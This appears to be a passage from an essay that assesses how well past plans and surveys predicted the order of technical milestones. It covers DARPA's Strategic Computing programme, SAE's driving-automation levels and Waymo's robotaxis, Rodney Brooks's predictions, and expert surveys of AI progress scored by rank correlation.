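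The design for the pilot's assistant called for five expert systems working together in real time, covering the mission, the state of the aircraft, the situation around it, tactics and communication with the pilot. The pilot would talk to the assistant over the noise of the cockpit. Contractors built parts of it, but Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never delivered the assistant.

Battle management did better. The Navy tested its software near the operations centre at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, using the same incoming data as the staff. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to fix. Roland and Shiman call this the most successful of the original applications and credit the close contact with users. It probably also helped that tracking which ships were ready didn't require computer vision. The software still fell far short of the system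 in the 1983 plan, which was to guess the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses and discuss them aloud with the commander.

Bad management is another explanation for the failures. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and budget crises followed in 1986 and 1987. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests instead that many of the goals were premature and ran into bottlenecks that nobody could have removed at the time.

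For vision, the second explanation seems stronger. Carnegie Mellon had its own vehicle, a converted van called Navlab, and didn't have to prepare it for yearly public demonstrations. Its researchers kept working after DARPA cancelled the Army vehicle, and in 1991 they still believed that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

Two people doubted early on that AI was as ripe as DARPA believed. Frederick Brooks (not the roboticist Rodney Brooks), who had led software development for IBM's System 360 computer, and Robert Everett, the president of the research company Mitre, dissented from an official review of the programme in 1984. Brooks worried that a generation of young scientists would waste their efforts on "unripe real problems".

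### When the planned abilities arrived

Speech recognition arrived first. By 1993 the programme had systems with a 10,000-word vocabulary that could recognise continuous speech from any speaker, as the chart required. Dictation software for continuous speech went on sale to consumers in 1997, although each user had to train it first.

Driving took much longer. In March 2004 DARPA held a $1 million race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, covered just over 7 miles of the 142-mile course. DARPA repeated the contest in October 2005 over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, averaging about 19 mph (31 km/h). In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among cars with human drivers. Six finished, and Carnegie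 Mellon won.

Stanley drove four times as far as the 1983 plan required, but navigation was easier because DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of satellite coordinates two hours before the start. The plan's vehicle was supposed to choose its own route and work out where it was by recognising landmarks, an ability that takes up two of the four steps on the vision chart. Satellite positioning let the contest vehicles skip those steps. The contests also didn't include reconnaissance, so neither quite matches the chart's last step.

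Open-ended language understanding arrived in the early 2020s with large language models. The chart's final language target is too vague to date as easily. Roland and Shiman judge that the programme's language systems, built for battle management, exceeded their milestones. These systems worked in a narrow field, and nobody could have held a general conversation with them.

Whether DARPA got the order right depends on which of these two standards we use. It had scheduled the last steps for speech and vision in fiscal 1992 and the last step for language in 1993, so its only ranking across the three fields put language last. If language means open-ended understanding, and we take the driving contests as the arrival of vision, language came after both speech and vision, as DARPA planned. If the programme's narrow systems count, language arrived more than ten years before vision, the reverse of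 the planned order.

Under either standard, the plan got the spacing wrong. DARPA expected the three fields to finish within about a year of one another. The first and last actually finished at least 12 years apart, and nearly 30 if language means open-ended understanding. Planners who needed all three at once would have been badly wrong even if the plan had predicted the order perfectly.

The plan's order held up better within a single field. Speech systems progressed from small vocabularies to large ones. Vehicles followed roads, then crossed open country, then drove in traffic. But it took 18 years to get from a demonstration, the vehicle's slow cross-country drive in 1987, to something like reliable performance in the desert race of 2005.

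### What the programme left behind

Defenders of the plan can point to a good deal of later technology, including speech recognition and parallel computing. The plan also contributed to the driving contests. William Whittaker, whose laboratory at Carnegie Mellon converted the van for Navlab, led the team that won in 2007. The Army vehicle carried an experimental laser scanner to measure distances, and laser scanners became standard on the contest vehicles. Kahn would probably have called this a success, since he had always cared more about the lower layers than the applications.

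These results suggest that DARPA spent much of its money on the right fields, but they provide little evidence about whether it knew the order in which those fields would mature. DARPA was funding chips, computers, speech, vision, language and expert systems at the same time, so it would have funded whichever matured first.

Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing also discounted neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Carnegie Mellon's second Navlab used them in the early 1990s. They later outperformed and replaced other methods in speech recognition, image recognition and language, three of the four functions in the middle of DARPA's pyramid.

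## The levels of driving automation

DARPA's plan gave dates for what a vehicle should be able to do. SAE International's scale instead sorts driving systems by how much work they leave to a person. SAE first issued the scale in January 2014, as standard J3016, so that engineers, lawyers and journalists would use the same words. The levels became semi-official in September 2016, when the US Department of Transportation told manufacturers to use them to classify their own vehicles, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

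### What the driver still has to do

A system's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works only under certain conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Where it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Car with automatic emergency braking |
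| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions | Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions | Mercedes's Drive Pilot |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive | None |

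Emergency braking is level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Ordinary cruise control is also level 0, since it holds a speed without reacting to other traffic. A level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without help, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. A level 5 car could still stop for a flood or a white-out, because a human driver would have to stop too. Brooks noted in January 2026 that nobody was claiming to have reached level 5.

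A system's level describes what the manufacturer designed it to do. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a later edition of the standard, explains that no set of tests can establish the level. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a level 3 car is still level 3 if its driver has fallen asleep. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge when a company has reached a level, which makes the levels poor milestones. The date of the first sale or public service is a better guide than the date of an announcement, because by then the company has to let customers rely on its claim.

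### How the levels became a timetable

SAE said in its 2014 summary that the levels did not imply an order of market introduction, but it also described "a step-wise progression through the levels". Many carmakers planned as if the levels were steps. In July 2016 BMW, the chipmaker Intel and the camera company Mobileye announced that they would bring fully autonomous driving to production cars by 2021. They described a progression from "eyes off" at level 3 to "mind off" at level 4 and "driver off" at level 5.

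A month later Ford promised instead to skip level 3 and have large numbers of level 4 cars, with no steering wheel or pedals, working for a ride-hailing service in 2021.

Both companies missed their dates. BMW began selling a level 3 system in 2024. In 2022, Ford closed Argo AI, which was developing its level 4 system, and shifted its focus to levels 2 and 3. Ford was still right that level 4 didn't have to wait for level 3, although Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was the company that showed this.

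Other executives' predicted dates were no more accurate. Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions they made around 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those 18 had come true, even late.

SAE strengthened its denial in 2021 by calling the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", which means that the numbers are labels and not a ranking. Level 4 isn't "better" than level 3 or level 2, and there is no level 2.5. The industry still treats the levels as a scale. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes Mercedes's current driver assistance as a "Level 2++" system. When Mercedes and BMW gave up level 3 for the time being, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, called the move "Rückschritt als Fortschritt" (a step back as progress), which assumes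 that the levels are ranked.

### Level 4 came first

| Date | Event | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Mercedes sells an S-Class that can steer and control its speed under supervision | 2 |
| July 2017 | Audi unveils an A8 with a system for motorway traffic jams | 3 |
| April 2020 | Audi abandons the system without ever having activated it for customers | 3 |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the public | 4 |
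| March 2021 | Honda begins leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a system for traffic jams | 3 |
| December 2021 | German regulators approve Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which goes on sale in 2022 | 3 |
| 2024 | BMW begins selling its system in the 7 Series | 3 |

Waymo's public service opened five months before the first level 3 car that customers could use. If we read the levels as a forecast, this order is wrong, but only narrowly, and partly because of the law. The international rules for approving level 3 systems came into force only in January 2021. If they had existed in 2017, Audi might have offered customers a level 3 car three years before Waymo's service opened.

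The inversion is larger if we judge by demonstrations. In DARPA's 2007 contest, ten years before Audi unveiled its system, vehicles drove among other cars with nobody aboard, although only on a closed base. An even older example is the driverless shuttles that have carried airport passengers for decades, which SAE classes as level 4 because they need no human to take over. Their job is much easier, though, because their enclosed tracks keep out weather and other traffic.

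### The problem of handing back control

A level 3 driver may stop watching the road but has to be ready to drive again when the car signals. Drivers using Mercedes's Drive Pilot had 10 seconds to respond, according to EVMagz. At 40 mph, the system's top speed in the United States, a car travels about 180 metres in that time. The system must either detect a problem that far ahead or handle it until the driver is ready. At 81 mph, the speed Mercedes wants its next level 3 system to reach, the car would travel about 360 metres.

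Drivers who have nothing to do soon stop paying attention. Waymo found this out in 2013, when it was still Google's self-driving car project and employees were testing a motorway system. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters in 2017 that the employees had napped, put on make-up and played with their phones. He said they found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The company stopped developing systems that relied on a driver taking over and concentrated on cars that didn't need one.

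A level 4 car avoids the problem because its passengers never have to be ready to drive. It has to be able to stop safely by itself, but that is easier on a slow city street than on a motorway. A Waymo taxi can therefore reach level 4 without its developers ever having found a reliable way to get a distracted driver to take over, which is the hardest part of level 3. Similarly, an AI system can reach a higher tier in a company's safety policy without having every ability described in the tiers below it.

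Level 3 was also hard to sell. According to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, American customers paid $2,500 a year, on top of the price of the hardware, to be able to look away from the road on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. In Germany the limit was 95 km/h, but Heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that too few customers found even this attractive. A taxi company gains much more from level 4, because it no longer has to pay a driver for the whole trip.

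### Driverless cars in late 2026

Mercedes has left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, but WardsAuto reports that it is still developing the faster level 3 system and testing level 4 taxis in Abu Dhabi. BMW has dropped level 3 from the updated 7 Series because of weak demand but is also continuing development (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*).

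Waymo's service reached 14 US cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet in each city, reproduced in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, total at least 3,600 cars, compared with about 1,800 in similar estimates for August 2025. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, its busiest month there. But its cars had no passenger for almost half the miles they drove (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

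Waymo expands by enlarging the areas where its cars may drive. In October it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five markets, about the size of Tesla's whole robotaxi zone in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It could keep expanding this way for years without producing a level 5 car, which would have no such boundaries.

### Whether the comparison is fair

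Waymo's cars work in areas the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff help them when they get stuck. Sceptics can argue that level 4 came first only because the mapping and remote help made it easier.

SAE International's *J3016* (2016) acknowledges that the levels combine what the human has to do and the conditions under which the system works into one scale, although the two are independent. Driving on open roads in bad weather at level 3 is harder than running a shuttle on an enclosed track at level 4. The conditions also differ between Honda's car in a Japanese traffic jam and Waymo's in suburban Phoenix.

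On motorways alone, the levels arrived in numerical order. Level 2 came in 2013 and level 3 in 2021. Level 4 followed in late 2025, when Waymo was carrying customers who had signed up for freeway rides on parts of two freeways near San Francisco. Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, so the service demonstrated that level 4 was possible there more than that it was reliable. On city streets, level 4 still came before level 3, since Waymo has carried the public there since 2020, while Honda, Mercedes and BMW sold their level 3 systems only for motorways.

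The objection about remote staff is harder to settle. According to Brooks, Waymo relies on customer agents to deal with passengers' reports, remote workers to tell a car what to do when it can't handle a situation, and gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open. Companies don't publish how often their cars need remote help, but Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. He therefore considers these services somewhat less than level 4.

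A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars relied on human help. Waymo had designed them to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests for a human to confirm that this was safe. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city until Waymo suspended the service.

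Under SAE's rules, remote help doesn't by itself disqualify a car from level 4. In SAE's example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote worker sees from the camera images that it is an empty bag and tells the car to drive on. The car would be level 3 if it relied on the remote worker to take over the driving when something failed. According to Brooks, Waymo's staff give advice and don't have to rescue a moving car within seconds. That seems enough to call the service level 4, although a car waiting in the middle of a junction is a poor example of a safe stop.

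The report card for the levels, if we treat them as a forecast that they would arrive from 1 to 5, depends on which of these comparisons we accept:

| What counts | Order of arrival | τ |
|---|---|---|
| First sale or public service on any public road | 1, 2, 4, 3 (5 open) | 0.8 |
| The same, but with airport shuttles as level 4 | 4, 1, 2, 3 (5 open) | 0.4 |
| Motorways only | 1, 2, 3, 4 (5 open) | 1 |
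| Public roads, without any service that uses remote staff | 1, 2, 3 (4 and 5 open) | 1 |

Even the 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because two pairs of levels took little foresight to put in order. Level 1 is either steering or speed control, level 2 is both together, and level 5 is level 4 without its limits.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars on 1 January 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he explains that he was responding to hype, including fears that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. Most of his dates are the earliest year he thought something could happen.

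| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Open |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | 2021 | Reached, if remote staff are allowed |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities, with the cars also used by human drivers | 2025 | Waymo is in 14 cities, but without the dual use |
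| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open |
| Driverless taxis that go to any address within a limited area of a major city | 2032 | Largely reached in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote staff |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village | 2035 | Open |

A prediction that something will arrive no earlier than a given date can't be proved wrong by a late arrival. This made a good record much easier to achieve, because most people in the field were too optimistic. Brooks's only serious risk was that something would arrive early, as the taxis in San Francisco appeared to do.

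He doesn't count them as a miss. He wrote in his January 2025 update that Waymo's service "looks and feels like this" eight years ahead of his date, but that humans were still involved. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own house.

In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction, allowing remote staff as long as nobody sat in the front seats. He then declared the prediction correct 18 months early, because he expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and thought it couldn't expand fivefold in a year. Waymo was in 14 cities by September and would need about three and a half times as many to reach 50, so he will probably still be right. But under the same relaxed definition, his 2032 prediction was wrong by about eight years. Comparing the order of the two predictions requires using the same definition for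 both.

Brooks expected cities to make driving easier for self-driving cars before the cars could handle ordinary streets. He predicted reserved lanes, marked stops and garages without people, and thought a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. By mid-2026 he knew of no city, except perhaps Singapore, that had considered such a ban. Waymo instead ran its cars among human drivers and hired people to help when the cars got stuck.

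## Expert surveys of AI milestones since 2016

Brooks chose his own predictions and made them alone. Surveys put the same list of abilities to hundreds of researchers, and the better ones define each ability precisely. One series began in 2016, when Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and four colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of 1,634 people, 352 replied, according to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

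The list had 32 milestones, each a single task. They ranged from beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds to proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording, which is often strict. For example, a laundry robot must fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it in less than a year, even if no lab chose to try.

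Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person answered for four of the 32 tasks, picked at random, so some tasks had as few as 24 forecasters. The predicted order therefore compares answers from mostly different groups of people, such as those asked about laundry and those asked about poker. A few unusual answers could swap two neighbouring tasks in that order.

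Among those who answered in years, the median researcher gave the World Series of Poker an even chance within 3 years, Angry Birds within 4 and laundry within 5.5. Fifteen of the 32 tasks got exactly 10 years. Only four were further off:

- translating a newly discovered language with the help of one bilingual document (20 years)
- writing a bestseller (30)
- matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates (35)
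- proving publishable theorems (50)

### Later surveys

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, led a separate one in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts from 296 researchers. Zhang's team reused 18 of the 2016 tasks but asked when someone would achieve each task and make the result public, not when it would become feasible. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 tasks moved earlier, even though the new criterion was harder to satisfy and should have moved them later. The forecast for the Putnam moved 29 years earlier, for a bestselling novel 25 and for publishable theorems 12. Respondents still expected Angry Birds to come first.

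Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes both. The team kept all 32 tasks and their wording, including tasks that AI could arguably do already. In 2023 it added seven more, such as finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

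ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The predicted dates for the 32 original tasks moved a year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. The researchers' predicted date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved much further, from 2060 to 2047, after barely changing between 2016 and 2022.

### Levermore's test of the 2016 forecasts

Two people graded the 2016 list in early 2023 and seem to have reached opposite conclusions about order. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, then calculated a Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance receives a penalty of 0.81 (0.9 squared) if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who gives everything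 a 50% chance scores 0.25.

The experts scored 0.19. When Levermore shuffled their dates among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest.

Levermore's revised text (2023) gives a score of 0.21 instead of 0.19, because he reclassified two milestones. He had first counted beating the best players of the strategy game Starcraft 2 as reached, and explaining a computer's moves in a game as not reached, but later reversed both. The Starcraft change didn't affect the score, because he had taken the experts' forecast as 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25 either way. He had taken the forecast for explaining moves as 10%, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, that increase adds 0.025 to the score, which accounts for the whole revision.

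The comparison with shuffled dates is weaker than it looks because Levermore shuffled them only once and drew an unusually bad order. His method gives an average score of 0.27 over all possible shuffles, and about one shuffle in nine would match or beat the experts' revised score. A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would arrive, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

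Levermore acknowledges that his rounding counted against the experts. They had given AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. For his cut-off of 5.5 years he used 10%, although a straight line between the two points gives about 24%. A finer method might have shown the experts to be more skilled at forecasting.

### Alexander's test of the 2022 forecasts

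The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list and agreed with Levermore on every milestone except the school essay, which he counted as reached. He was impressed by the timing of the 2016 forecasts. The experts had been too early about as often as too late, and they had given AI an even chance of writing the essay by 2023, the year he thought it succeeded.

The 2022 forecasts did far worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the experts expected and none arrived later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened when the experts answered. For example, the program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. Alexander also found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that experts thought AI would solve soonest and those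 it did solve.

Levermore and Alexander were scoring different surveys, and they used different measures. A Brier score depends on the overall pace as well as the order, so forecasters can do well by expecting roughly the right number of arrivals. A correlation ignores the pace. To compare the two surveys fairly, we can use Alexander's arrival dates for both and count inversions as before:

| Survey | Pairs in the right order | Inverted | Tied | τ | τ without ties |
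|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 135 | 66 | 85 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2022 | 139 | 57 | 90 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The experts surveyed in 2022 predicted the order of milestones no worse than those surveyed in 2016, and perhaps slightly better. Both groups did better than chance, but not by much. Predictions of timing were less accurate in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one.

Alexander has a plausible explanation for this. Many respondents had probably never thought hard about these tasks, so they chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as a few for something easy and ten for something harder. People who answered this way in both 2016 and 2022 would give dates six years later the second time. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. This habit makes the dates inaccurate when progress speeds up, but it can leave the predicted order mostly unchanged.

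It also produces many ties. The 2022 respondents put 16 of the 32 milestones in 2027, so their forecast gives little information about the order of those 16.

### Mathematics and the rest of the list by December 2026

The two mathematics milestones had seemed the most likely to arrive near the end. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

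The olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates, so these results are only indirect evidence for the Putnam milestone. But the milestone requires only that a leading lab could match the best entrants within a year if it tried, which is hard to doubt after a perfect olympiad score. July 2026 is a cautious date for the milestone, because the gold-medal scores of 2025 might already have been enough.

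AI progress in research mathematics soon followed. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten problems in the second round of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). In October OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to problems from across mathematics (Palazzolo, *How OpenAI Beat Math*). That month it also published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

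A proof of the local smoothing conjecture would easily meet the standard of a top journal. But the milestone also requires the AI to come up with the theorems itself, and a human posed this conjecture. If we accept October 2026 as the date for publishable theorems, they arrived about 40 years before the 2016 survey's median forecast. The Putnam milestone arrived about 25 years early.

The 2023 respondents made a similar mistake about famous open problems. They expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply before AI solved one of these problems without human help. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems the question was meant to cover. The human involvement may disqualify this proof under the survey's wording, but machines still cannot do every human task.

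Robots have also reached one milestone, worded in 2016 as beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. The humanoid that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged about 2 minutes 23 seconds per kilometre. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, while the best human runners need more than 12 and a half.

The table below combines the 2016 medians from AI Impacts with the 2022 medians and arrival dates from Alexander, and adds the three milestones reached in 2026. "After early 2023" means only that Alexander had not counted the task as reached by then. AI has probably achieved several of these tasks since then, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person.

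| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2024 | After early 2023 |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beat the best Starcraft 2 players | 2021 | 2025 | After early 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | 2027 | After early 2023 |
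| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | After early 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | After early 2023 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2023 | 2027 | After early 2023 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
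| Recognise an object after one picture | 2024 | 2027 | After early 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after as many games as they have played | 2024–25 | 2032 | After early 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
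| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain a computer's moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Outrun people over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | April 2026 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | After early 2023 (disputed) |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | After early 2023 |
| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | After early 2023 |
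| Play a random new game like a novice | 2026 | 2032 | After early 2023 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | After early 2023 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | After early 2023 |
| Imitate a particular singer's songs | 2026 | 2027 | After early 2023 |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 2026 | 2027 | After early 2023 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 2036 | 2032 | After early 2023 |
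| Write a bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | After early 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | By July 2026 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | October 2026 |

### Six milestones, then all 32

The 2016 forecasts predicted the order of six of these milestones poorly. The experts expected Angry Birds first, then laundry, school essays, simple Python code, the Putnam and publishable theorems. Python code came first, then essays, the Putnam and theorems.

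If Angry Birds and laundry are both still open, there are 14 comparable pairs. Each of these two tasks is inverted with all four of the milestones that have arrived, and essays and Python are inverted as well. That makes nine inversions and only five pairs in the right order:

τ = (5 − 9) / 14 = −0.29

This is worse than the average for a random order. But the result depends heavily on the two supposedly easy tasks. If labs had managed both in 2024, before the mathematics results, only five or six of the 15 pairs would be inverted, depending on which of the two came first, and τ would be 0.33 or 0.2.

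At least one milestone, folding laundry, had probably not been met by the end of 2025. Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a T-shirt the right way out and fold it, but Holson's rules allowed it ten times as long as a person takes. The 2016 survey wording requires a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee.

A stricter reading of the theorem milestone changes the score less. If the milestone requires AI to choose its own theorems, and AI has not yet done so, then it has not been reached either. Seven of the 12 remaining pairs are then inverted, and τ is −0.17.

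By 2022 researchers had corrected the worst of these errors. The median respondent that year expected the Putnam milestone in 2027 and publishable theorems in 2037. The 2022 dates score 0.14 on the same six milestones.

The six are also a biased sample, because they include the experts' worst mistakes. Over the whole list, the 2016 forecasts had a τ of 0.24 in early 2023. The effect of the three arrivals of 2026 depends on whether and when the 18 milestones without a later date arrived. If all 18 are still open, the Putnam and the theorems arrived before 18 milestones that were forecast to come first, and τ falls to 0.09. If all 18 arrived before the three, the pairs that include the three raise τ to 0.33. Some of the 18 have probably arrived and others probably haven't, so τ is likely to be between these two figures. Even 0.09 is far better than the six examples suggest.

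Five milestones in games and robotics (Angry Birds, StarCraft, the quick Atari test, Go and laundry) account for 37 of the 66 inversions in the 2016 forecasts up to early 2023. The experts expected these within nine years and tasks involving text and code in ten, but the text and code tasks arrived first. Levermore noticed the same pattern in 2023 and wasn't sure it would continue. It did continue in mathematics, partly because computers can check many of the answers automatically.

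### How the question changes the order

The researchers who gave probabilities ranked some tasks differently from those who gave years. Those asked for years put essays at 7 years and simple Python code at 10, which is the wrong order. Those asked for the chance within ten years ranked the two correctly, giving Python 50% and essays 25%. Grace and colleagues combined both groups in their 2017 paper and got 8.2 years for Python and 9.6 for essays. With that order, eight of the 14 pairs in the example are inverted instead of nine.

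The effect on the whole list is larger. Ranking the 32 milestones by their estimated probability of being feasible within ten years raises τ in early 2023 from 0.24 to 0.35. The two groups were random halves of the same pool of researchers, so the difference comes either from the wording or from random variation in small samples. Either way, a single published ranking makes the experts' view of the order look firmer than it was.

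The experts' answers about human-level AI were logically inconsistent. The combined 2016 forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and an even chance of being able to do every job by 2138. Jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the second date should not be 77 years later than the first. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey.

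Grace and colleagues don't know why the question about jobs drew later forecasts. It came after questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which may have led people to imagine the difficulties more vividly. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that framing effects this large are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They still think the average of many noisy answers can be useful, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

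### Feasible or done

The 2016 definition of feasible makes it hard to prove a forecast wrong. If nobody has built a program that beats the best Angry Birds players, perhaps the task is difficult, or perhaps no leading lab has spent a year on a game with little commercial value. Levermore and Alexander could count only public successes, so their dates show when someone achieved a task and announced it, which may be long after it became feasible.

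This delay can distort the order, because labs work hardest on abilities that they can sell or that bring prestige. Leaving Angry Birds off the list raises the 2016 experts' τ in early 2023 from 0.24 to 0.28. Zhang and colleagues asked about public achievements, which made the forecasts easier to check but required respondents to predict what labs would choose to do as well as what they could do.

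The graders also had to decide what counted as success. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind announced a system called Agent57. Levermore and Alexander both left the milestone unresolved. Accepting the 2020 date would lower the 2016 τ from 0.24 to 0.19, because the Atari milestone would then have arrived before several tasks that the experts expected sooner.

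Whether language models have met the Python milestone is also debatable. It assumes that the system is given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard sorting method. Language models are trained on huge amounts of published code, including many copies of quicksort. They pass if the condition applies only to what a user types in, but fail if it also covers training. Few people in 2016 would have seen a need to specify which was meant.

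### Forecasters with a track record

AI researchers are not trained forecasters. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have a good record on other questions, but according to figures quoted by Alexander, their AI forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by a smaller margin than their forecasts in general. The AI questions may just have been harder.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, and specialists in the tournament's subjects gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The AI researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 gave a median date of 2027 for the Putnam. They seem to have had a better idea of how soon AI would do well in contest mathematics, although the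 two questions are not the same.

Benjamin Todd reached a similar conclusion in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored a year and a half of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

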